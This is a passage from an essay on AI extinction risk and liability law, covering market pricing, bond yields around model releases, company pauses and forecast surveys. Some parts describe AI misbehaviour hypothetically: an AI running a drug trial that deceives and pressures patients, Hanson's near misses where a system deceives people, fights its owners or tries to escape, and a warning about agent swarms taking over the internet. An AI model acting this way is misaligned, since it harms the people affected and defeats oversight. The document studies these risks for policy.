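The AI share loses $10 in both of the last two rows, but only the accident gives him a reason to prefer the food company, because if everyone dies, his food shares are worthless too. He might decide to save less and spend more, but that would hurt all companies alike. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general rule that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which money still has value.

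Limited liability matters only in the last row. If shareholders also owed $500 a share after the accident, the AI share would be worth $40, and the company would have to raise money on much worse terms. The same rule would change nothing in the extinction row, so the objection is right about that case. But investors also don't charge the company for the danger it creates. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, and the world's other assets are worth $500 trillion. The added risk takes about $10 billion off the value of the company and $5 trillion off everything else. Shareholders who owned nothing else would gain from a project that added this risk if it earned them more than $10 billion.

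An investor who owns a little of everything through an index fund has more reason to object, because he also bears part of the $5 trillion. But selling his AI shares wouldn't help, since the project would continue under new owners. He would have to outvote the management, which Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't do.

Anthropic's share sale shows how little we can learn from investors' willingness to buy. In its October 2026 prospectus, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, in what *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes as the largest listing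 in history.

Buying the shares doesn't show that investors dismissed the warning, because an investor who believed it had no safer shares to buy instead. The sale is better evidence of how investors viewed lawsuits and smaller accidents, since they could have avoided those losses by buying something else. The warning also doesn't show how seriously Anthropic's leaders take extinction, because companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

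### What interest rates might reveal

Interest rates could be more informative, because they depend on whether people want to save at all. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that people who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to make everyone rich, because they expect to need their savings less. Either belief leaves less money to lend and pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation).

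In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is:

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (growth rate × how fast extra consumption loses its value)

If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and the multiplier is 1, the rate is 3%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5%. Without that risk, growth of 30% a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for successful "transformative AI", would raise the rate from 3% to 31%.

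Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term interest rates. For extinction risk, they had to rely on other research linking the risk of death to saving.

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. In both cases, investors as a group were not behaving as though they expected to die soon.

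But low interest rates don't rule out a moderate risk. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, which would raise rates by only a third of a percentage point, and many other things move rates by that much. Yet in a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that human-level AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad at 10%. An investor who believes in the danger also has little reason to correct the market. He could bet on rising interest rates, but he would profit only if other investors came to share his fear before a catastrophe.

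### Bond yields when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return an investor earns by buying it at its current price. If the releases made investors expect either abundance or extinction sooner, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release.

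Other news moves bond prices every day, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for having tested many kinds of bond, they found that random dates would produce a result at least as extreme about 4% of the time (p = 0.04) for the three weeks on either side of a release, and 13% of the time for six weeks on either side. A second test, which allowed for one company's release prompting another's, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence that yields fell around releases is therefore moderate, and stronger for the shorter period.

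The fall was clearest around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive earlier. For these, the first test gave 0.7% and 4%. The other 13 releases had no clear effect. This difference makes coincidence less likely, but the direction is still the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest for good news about AI progress.

The releases may have made investors less afraid of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that this would require each release to reduce the yearly chance investors assigned to an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over 30 releases. Investors would have had to start out believing the yearly chance was at least 2.93%, which amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years. It is hard to believe that people buying 30-year bonds at low rates thought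 this.

Andrews and Farboodi also argue against this explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. Both would be worthless if everyone died, so a change in the chance of extinction should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so something else must have contributed.

The fall in yields would also make sense if each release lowered the annual consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points. Other economists think the fall is compatible with faster growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Shareholders get much of the new wealth, while people who mainly hold bonds may fear for their wages and want to save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches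 people who already save a large part of their income, which raises demand for safe investments.

Another explanation, given by thetwocents in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that growth would make US government bonds safer by helping the government pay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US default mostly followed its usual course. They also cite Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, and a complete explanation would have to account for that too.

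The S&P 500 share index and Nvidia's share price showed no clear response to the releases. Bond investors do seem to react to AI, but nobody has shown that they react to the risk of extinction. Even if they did, higher interest rates would make borrowing more expensive for food companies as well as AI companies.

### Why the signatories kept building

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic went on building more capable systems after signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Three explanations would lead to different behaviour:

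| Why a leader keeps building | Would he slow down alone? | Would he support a law slowing everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks the risk is negligible | No | Only for business reasons |
| He accepts the risk for what he might gain | Yes, if a delay improves his own odds enough | Yes, on the same condition |
| He fears that a rival will go ahead | Briefly, if he has a lead | Yes |

The leaders' own reasons mostly concern rivals. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. The email was private until Musk sued OpenAI, but Altman was writing to a possible backer who was already worried about Google.

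Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers worked on problems like cancer. In 2026 he proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models from every company, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a different version of the argument. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that the risks depend heavily on the choices AI developers make, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Since many others can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters that some of them do it well. He hopes Anthropic's example will push its competitors to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also encourages competitors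 to race, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

Amodei's position doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. He is worried enough to have warned in September, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that within 6 to 12 months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. But he also thinks his company can make the danger small, which resembles the confidence that strengthens the motive to race in Tan's model.

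None of these reasons includes the speaker's own death, although people who raise the objection expect that to be the strongest restraint. The omission is only weak evidence against them, since a chief executive may not want to discuss their own death in public.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A leader might well add this condition either because he feared that a rival would go ahead or because he wanted to protect his market share.

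Anthropic held back one model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by doing this, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By August, Siegler thought development of the most advanced models had almost paused, although the companies had no formal agreement.

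Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman quickly agreed and Musk expressed support, but President Trump was sceptical, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of UA.News' article. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety. It later said the pause had made it lose ground to competitors, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

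These pauses are evidence against the assumption in Tan's model that a rival is certain to go ahead. If each company has seen another stop, even briefly, the size of a possible disaster should have some effect on its decision. But the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and two more models in November.

Anthropic's prospectus also suggests limits to how far the company would go alone. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that most measures to slow development would have to cover the whole industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Losing here means losing business, which is a different fear from being killed by a rival's system.

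On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the aim was to deal with safety and security concerns. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph that gives the minimum delay as six weeks. Amodei calls this substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

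Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or decide when the safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. Smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for some of the lost time.

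All this counts against the idea that Anthropic's leaders think the risk is negligible, but it doesn't rule out a selfish gamble. By the figures in Bostrom's model, an average person has about a 0.3% chance of dying during a six-week delay. A purely selfish person should therefore accept the delay if it reduced the extinction risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Fear of smaller losses could also partly explain the delay. One of its purposes was to protect the model from theft, which a company would want to prevent even if the model could never hurt anyone.

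Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this does not show that investors welcomed the delay. The stock joined the MSCI share indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it, and investors could have read about the delay a month earlier.

Amodei also asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic would wait 14 days voluntarily. He wants regulators to be able to ban dangerous models, and he says complying with the new rules should not excuse a company from liability for harm.

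Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later, proposing a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future. But OpenAI wants common rules, because otherwise careful companies will lose to careless ones. It has asked lawmakers whether competitors may legally agree to slow down, since a court might treat such an agreement as a cartel.

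Fear of rivals could explain this combination of brief pauses and support for laws that bind everyone, but commercial interest could explain much of it too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks a slower race would suit the companies because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious because businesses usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI openly and mostly distrust the industry.

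A law that slowed every company but gave the leaders no advantage over smaller ones could separate these motives. Someone who really feared a rival's system should support it even if it hurt his own business. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which makes protectionism a less convincing explanation, but he lets regulators decide where the threshold lies.

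### People who would not mind being replaced

The objection also assumes that everyone regards extinction as a total loss, but some people who have worked on AI for decades do not. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and that people could take pride in being surpassed by them. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" was inevitable. He said people could choose to be horrified or to think of AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements.

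Neither view amounts to wanting anyone killed. Sutton's phrase covers people who enhance themselves with technology, and humanity could also dwindle over many generations. But someone who thinks this way may see the replacement of humanity by AI as a much smaller loss than other people would. Suppose he values a future in which AI serves people at 100 and a future without advanced AI at 60. If he values replacement at 0, he should accept up to a 40% risk of it. If he values it at 30, he should accept up to 57%, and if he values it at 60 or more, any risk. His own death would still matter to him, but he might expect to die before the replacement was complete.

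This view probably doesn't explain why the three companies kept building. OpenAI's leaders say they would give up superintelligence to keep humans in control, and Anthropic's founders wrote to shareholders that they wanted to help the world avoid AI's dangers. But the view still counts against the claim that extinction deters everyone. An owner who sees AI systems as his heirs may not think that losing his life and his company would mean losing everything, and no court could make him compensate the people who disagreed.

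## Forecasts: how the mix of catastrophe types changes the argument

Courts can make owners pay only for disasters that people survive, so how much the objection matters depends partly on which disasters are likely. Changing the liability rule would achieve nothing if AI could cause extinction but nothing smaller. But if AI is far more likely to cause accidents costing trillions of dollars than to cause extinction, the rule could matter a great deal, even to someone who worries about both.

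### Surveys that separate extinction from lesser disasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts of both catastrophe and extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and included experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe by this standard, since even the Black Death took decades to kill about a fifth of the world's people.

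The median forecasts for disasters caused by AI were:

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The median forecasts were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, but the typical expert didn't necessarily give a 9% chance to a catastrophe short of extinction. Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 12% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 10% and 2% respectively. The medians are 12% and 2%, which are ten points apart, yet the three experts' chances of a catastrophe without extinction are 1%, 2% and 18%, with a median of only 2%. The table suggests that both groups thought lesser catastrophes more likely than extinction, but it doesn't show by how much.

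The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group persuaded the other much.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked for forecasts, this time from 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* puts the worried group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, against 0.12% for the sceptics. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. When the institute asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the medians rose to 32% and 1%. So both groups thought a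 disaster could kill most people without meeting the definition. An AI takeover that killed billions might not have met it either, if enough people and economic activity remained.

More recent figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts from May and June 2026:

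| Disaster caused by AI | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

Slow progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Superforecasters put the chance of the smaller disaster at 70%, and the public puts it at 35%. The institute's summary has no separate figure for extinction.

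Limited liability matters most for disasters costing perhaps a few trillion dollars, and the panel's questions don't isolate disasters of that size. At $14.2 million per death, an accident that killed 50 people would cost $710 million, which any leading AI company could pay. Anthropic could pay $100 billion from the money it has on hand. But a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would cost far more than any owners could pay, and the courts might not survive it.

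### Surveys that join extinction to something else

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and its results are probably the most widely quoted. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the latest survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 eligible respondents. Their median answer to the main question about extreme outcomes was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

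AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10% might think extinction has a 10% chance, or that extinction has a 0.1% chance and permanent disempowerment has a 9.9% chance. AI Impacts used several versions of the question, but combining the answers doesn't separate the two outcomes. The question also leaves out every catastrophe from which people recover, so the answers can't be used to compare those catastrophes with extinction.

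The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, but the objection depends on owners expecting to die, and some of them might live through disempowerment. Someone who thinks AI will probably take control without killing people has less reason to expect self-preservation to restrain founders than someone who expects everyone to die, even if both answer 10%. For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter, since abolishing limited liability would have almost no direct effect on either outcome.

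The answers also vary too much for the median to represent a consensus. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Those researchers' beliefs would be the most useful for predicting what the companies will do.

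Other uses of the question have the same limitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version from people at a Harvard event about AI risk, probably in part because worried people were more likely to come. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 AI models given the original question. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which may include the surveys of human experts.

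The 2026 Delphi study covers smaller disasters but groups them with extinction. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous answers, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

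"Catastrophic" in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of losses. The full scale, published by the research group MIT FutureTech, puts an "existential threat to humanity" in the same top category, so an expert who expected a $100 billion computer failure and one who expected extinction would have given the same answer. The 2022 tournament set a much higher threshold of about 800 million deaths, which helps explain why its forecasts for 2030, 0.01% and 0.35%, were so much lower than these.

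The experts' other answers suggest that most of them had survivable disasters in mind. They rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, but users and the general public as highly to extremely vulnerable. All three groups would be equally vulnerable to extinction. This is indirect evidence, because the experts rated vulnerability to each risk as a whole, not to its worst outcome.

### Three forecasts for the same company

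No survey gives the required split, so the best option is to try several splits and see how much the answer changes. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and could cause either a bounded catastrophe costing $10 trillion or human extinction. At $14.2 million per life, as before, the extinction of 8.2 billion people would cost about $116 quadrillion.

Three imaginary forecasters disagree about the risks. Anna gives a 10% chance of the bounded catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Ben gives 5% to each. Cleo gives the bounded catastrophe only 0.5% and extinction 10%. Assume for now that the owners have another $9 trillion between them, so that without limited liability they could pay for the whole bounded catastrophe. Abolishing the rule would then add $9 trillion to what they pay if it happens:

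| | Expected cost added for owners | Expected harm the company does not pay for | Added cost as a share of that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $900 billion | $117 trillion | 0.8% |
| Ben | $450 billion | $5.8 quadrillion | 0.008% |
| Cleo | $45 billion | $11.6 quadrillion | 0.0004% |

Anna thinks the bounded catastrophe is 100 times more likely than extinction, but extinction still makes up more than 99% of the unpaid harm. On all three forecasts, limited liability explains very little of the gap between what the company would pay and the harm it might do. This supports the objection's claim that limited liability has little to do with extinction, but not its claim that nobody can externalize extinction.

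Real forecasters are hard to match to these three. The tournament's experts, with medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, seem to fall between Anna and Ben, and would be closer to Anna if their forecasts had included smaller disasters. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, sounds more like Cleo. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. But he also mentioned devastating cyberattacks, so he may think smaller catastrophes are likely too. All these forecasts concern AI in general, not a single company. If ten similar companies each caused a tenth of the risk, the added costs in the table would be a tenth as large, but the shares would stay the same.

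The $9 trillion is a high assumption, because it is 24 times Musk's wealth in 2025 and a court might be able to recover far less from a company's ordinary shareholders. If the owners could contribute only $500 billion, abolishing limited liability would add $50 billion on Anna's forecast, $25 billion on Ben's and $2.5 billion on Cleo's.

Anna's 0.8% also depends on valuing every life at the American figure. At $404,000 per life, the World Bank's estimate for a much poorer country, extinction would cost about $3.3 quadrillion and Anna's share would rise to 21%. The same change would raise Ben's share only to about 0.3% and Cleo's to about 0.01%.

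### What the share leaves out

Even a small share of the harm could have a large effect on behaviour, since $900 billion could pay for many precautions. The effect depends on how much the rule adds to the losses the owners already face.

Even under limited liability, these owners would lose the company, their other $9 trillion and their lives in an extinction, which comes to slightly more than $10 trillion if there are 1,000 of them. Owners who agree with Anna therefore expect to lose about $10 billion from extinction and, under limited liability, $100 billion from the bounded catastrophe. Abolishing limited liability adds $900 billion to this $110 billion, making their expected loss about nine times as large. Owners who agree with Cleo already expect to lose about $1 trillion from extinction, so the $45 billion that abolition adds hardly changes their expected loss.

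Now suppose the company can buy safety measures for $20 billion each, and every measure halves both risks. Owners who agree with Anna would save $55 billion from the first measure and $27.5 billion from the second, but less than $14 billion from the third, so they stop at two. The same calculation gives:

| | Bought under limited liability | Bought if owners owe the debts | Worth buying for society |
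|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 19 |

On Anna's forecast, the three extra measures cut the risk of extinction from 0.025% to about 0.003%, although the owners buy them almost entirely because they fear having to pay for the smaller disaster. On Cleo's forecast, the owners have already bought five measures out of fear for their own lives and wealth, and the new rule makes no difference. It would lead them to buy one more only at certain uncommon prices. The objection that the rule is irrelevant is therefore correct on Cleo's forecast, but the owners still buy only 5 of the 19 measures that society needs.

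The shares in the earlier table are also a poor guide to how much good the change would do. Ben's share is about a hundredth of Anna's, and his owners buy only one extra measure. But that measure lowers a much larger extinction risk, from about 0.31% to 0.16%. If an extinction is valued at $116 quadrillion, that reduction is worth about $180 trillion, compared with $25 trillion for Anna's three measures.

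### When the precautions do not overlap

These results assume that every measure works equally well against both dangers. But measures against the bounded catastrophe might do nothing about extinction. For example, a company might stop its customers from using a model for cyberattacks without learning anything about whether the model would deceive its developers. If all the measures were like this, abolishing limited liability would leave the risk of extinction unchanged on all three forecasts. It could still be worthwhile because it would make the bounded catastrophe less likely.

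Between these extremes, even a slight overlap can outweigh everything else. Suppose the new rule halves the chance of the bounded catastrophe and changes the chance of extinction by only one part in 200. The table gives the expected benefit to everyone, before subtracting the cost of the precautions:

| Effect on extinction risk | Anna | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5% of its previous level | $1.1 trillion | $29 trillion | $58 trillion |
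| No change | $500 billion | $250 billion | $25 billion |
| Rises by 0.5% of its previous level | −$82 billion | −$29 trillion | −$58 trillion |

The outcome in the last row could happen if the threat of lawsuits drew safety researchers away from studying loss of control. On Anna's forecast, the harm would outweigh the benefit once this shift raised the risk of extinction by 0.43% of its previous level, from 0.1% to 0.10043%. On Ben's forecast a relative rise of 0.0043% would be enough, and on Cleo's a relative rise of 0.0002%. Nobody could measure changes this small, so the decision depends on whether the precautions against ordinary disasters are likely to help or hinder the work to prevent extinction.

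Counting future generations makes this more important. If the loss of all future people made extinction 100 times worse, selfish owners would behave as before, but Anna's 0.8% would fall to about 0.008%. The change in extinction risk needed to outweigh the benefit would also be 100 times smaller. A defender of the objection could cite the smaller share as further evidence that limited liability is irrelevant, while a critic could reply that any spillover, however small, would now matter more.

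### How much overlap to expect

Efforts to reduce one type of AI risk may reduce others too. Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to imagine that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The expected severity of all 24 risks fell, though by different amounts. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm fell by about 10 percentage points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and by about 8 points to 9% for misaligned AI. The researchers argue that because a single model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, changes to the model itself could reduce several risks at once, such as training it to follow its developers' intentions, protecting it from theft and filtering its answers.

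This is weaker evidence than it may appear. The experts were imagining a broad effort by companies and governments, and each could imagine different policies. One might have pictured a separate programme for every risk, in which case all the risks would fall without any overlap between the programmes. Liability would also give companies a narrower motive than the one in the question, namely to reduce their legal bills.

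The accidents that forecasters expect suggest that precautions against smaller AI disasters might have limited overlap with precautions against extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that disasters causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would most often come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A power company could prevent many such errors by keeping a manual override or testing an AI system before connecting it to the grid, but neither precaution would do much about a superintelligent system that hid its intentions. Protecting a model from theft could help against both dangers, since thieves might use it for a cyberattack or remove its safeguards and keep developing it.

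The size of the accidents that courts punish may also affect which precautions companies choose. Customers already give companies a reason to avoid many product failures and small accidents, as Trout points out, so liability adds more incentive to prevent catastrophes that mainly hurt other people. Preventing those is probably more like preventing extinction than fixing a faulty chatbot is. But he also cites research showing that insurers sometimes encourage clients to reduce their liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. If AI companies responded to lawsuits this way, stricter liability might not reduce even the smaller risks.

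Smaller disasters could also reduce the risk of larger ones by frightening governments into action. Some of the institute's forecasters thought AI was unlikely to kill 10% of humanity because earlier disasters would lead to protective laws. If they are right, a liability rule that prevented those disasters without reducing the larger danger could delay the laws and make extinction more likely. Fear of a lawsuit might lead a company to investigate a near miss thoroughly and find the larger danger before anyone dies. But it might also lead the company to keep the near miss secret, so governments would get no warning until something worse happened.

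## Legal proposals: charging for extinction risk in advance

A law requiring any company that causes human extinction to pay $116 quadrillion would deter nobody, because nobody would be left to sue and the owners would already have lost everything a court could take. Under current American law, the damages might not even be large. Weil told AXRP that in most states, a dead person's estate can claim only for what the person suffered before dying, such as pain and hospital bills, and relatives can claim only for what they lose by the death. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no hospital bills or surviving relatives, so the damages would be zero. Weil doubts that judges would apply the rules so literally.

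The alternative is to charge companies for extinction risk in advance. Some proposals would charge a company after its dangerous system has caused a smaller accident, and others would require payment before the company trains or releases the system. Limited liability matters much more in the first case, because a company that owes money after an accident can go bankrupt and leave the debt unpaid. A company that has to pay first can't go ahead without the money.

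### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging for extinction risk through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to discourage bad conduct. His main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some fall ill. The company didn't intend this, but it couldn't have ruled out beforehand that such a system would do something worse. Weil would make the company pay for the patients' injuries and also for having risked larger disasters.

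Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the harm the company should have expected from disasters too large for any court to deal with. It equals the size of each disaster multiplied by its probability.
- CP is this plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensation due to everyone the system injured.
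- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the larger risk. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the larger risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

In an example using the figures from Weil's interview, the drug-trial system has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk adds 100 expected deaths and the second adds 8,200. At $14.2 million per death, N is about $118 billion.

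Suppose also that the system deceived 100 patients and gave another 100 the wrong dose, and that each patient suffered $1 million of harm. Making the system honest would greatly reduce the larger risk, so EP is 0.9 for the deceived patients. Correcting its arithmetic would hardly affect that risk, so EP is 0.1 for the others. The formula then gives:

| | Deceived patients | Patients given the wrong dose |
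|---|---|---|
| Compensation for each | $1 million | $1 million |
| Punitive damages for each | $1.06 billion | $118 million |
| Punitive damages for the group | $106 billion | $12 billion |

If the company had corrected the arithmetic beforehand, the deceived patients would have received $1.18 billion each, and the total would still have been $118 billion. The company could reduce its punitive damages only by reducing the larger risk or preventing every injury. Weil suggests paying part of the money into a fund for AI safety, since a patient who suffered $1 million of harm doesn't need $1 billion in compensation.

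A jury would have to estimate N, and Weil thinks tests of the AI system could help. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate whether it could do so, and another whether it would if it could. The sum of these estimated risks would be a minimum, because the testers might have missed some dangers. The jury would also have to ignore hindsight and ask what a reasonable person with the company's information would have thought when the company deployed the system. Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes, but says this matters little if they err equally in both directions, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

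Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is less confident. He thinks the estimates would vary so much that a company might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research. This seems plausible, because persuading a jury that the chance of extinction was one in ten million instead of one in a million would save the company in the example about $105 billion.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that avoids estimating the risk. He did so in *Foom Liability*, the blog post to which the LessWrong post of the same name replied. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, for example when a system tries to escape but fails. He would charge:

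damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M and F. N has a different meaning here: it is the number of Hanson's eight warning signs that contributed to the harm. The signs are that the system:

- was improving itself;
- was acting as an agent;
- could do a wide range of tasks;
- deceived people intentionally;
- had owners who monitored it negligently;
- had greatly changed its values;
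- fought its owners for control of itself;
- stole other people's property.

The deceived patients suffered $100 million of harm. If four of the signs contributed to it and M is $10 million, the company owes about $8.9 billion when F is 3 and $1.1 trillion when F is 10. Hanson wanted a policy that people could accept whatever they thought of the risk, but their choice of F would probably depend on how large they thought the risk was. Weil objects that the formula gives every sign equal weight and that several signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have plenty of discretion.

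Either formula would require a large change in the law. American courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In the drug-trial example, the punitive damages are 590 times as large as the compensation. The economists Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, and the courts have not adopted even that. Weil therefore expects his proposal to need legislation, though he admits that when legislatures change this area of law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He thinks his proposal would have a better chance if lawmakers were already considering something more drastic, such as a ban on the most powerful systems.

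### When the award is larger than the company

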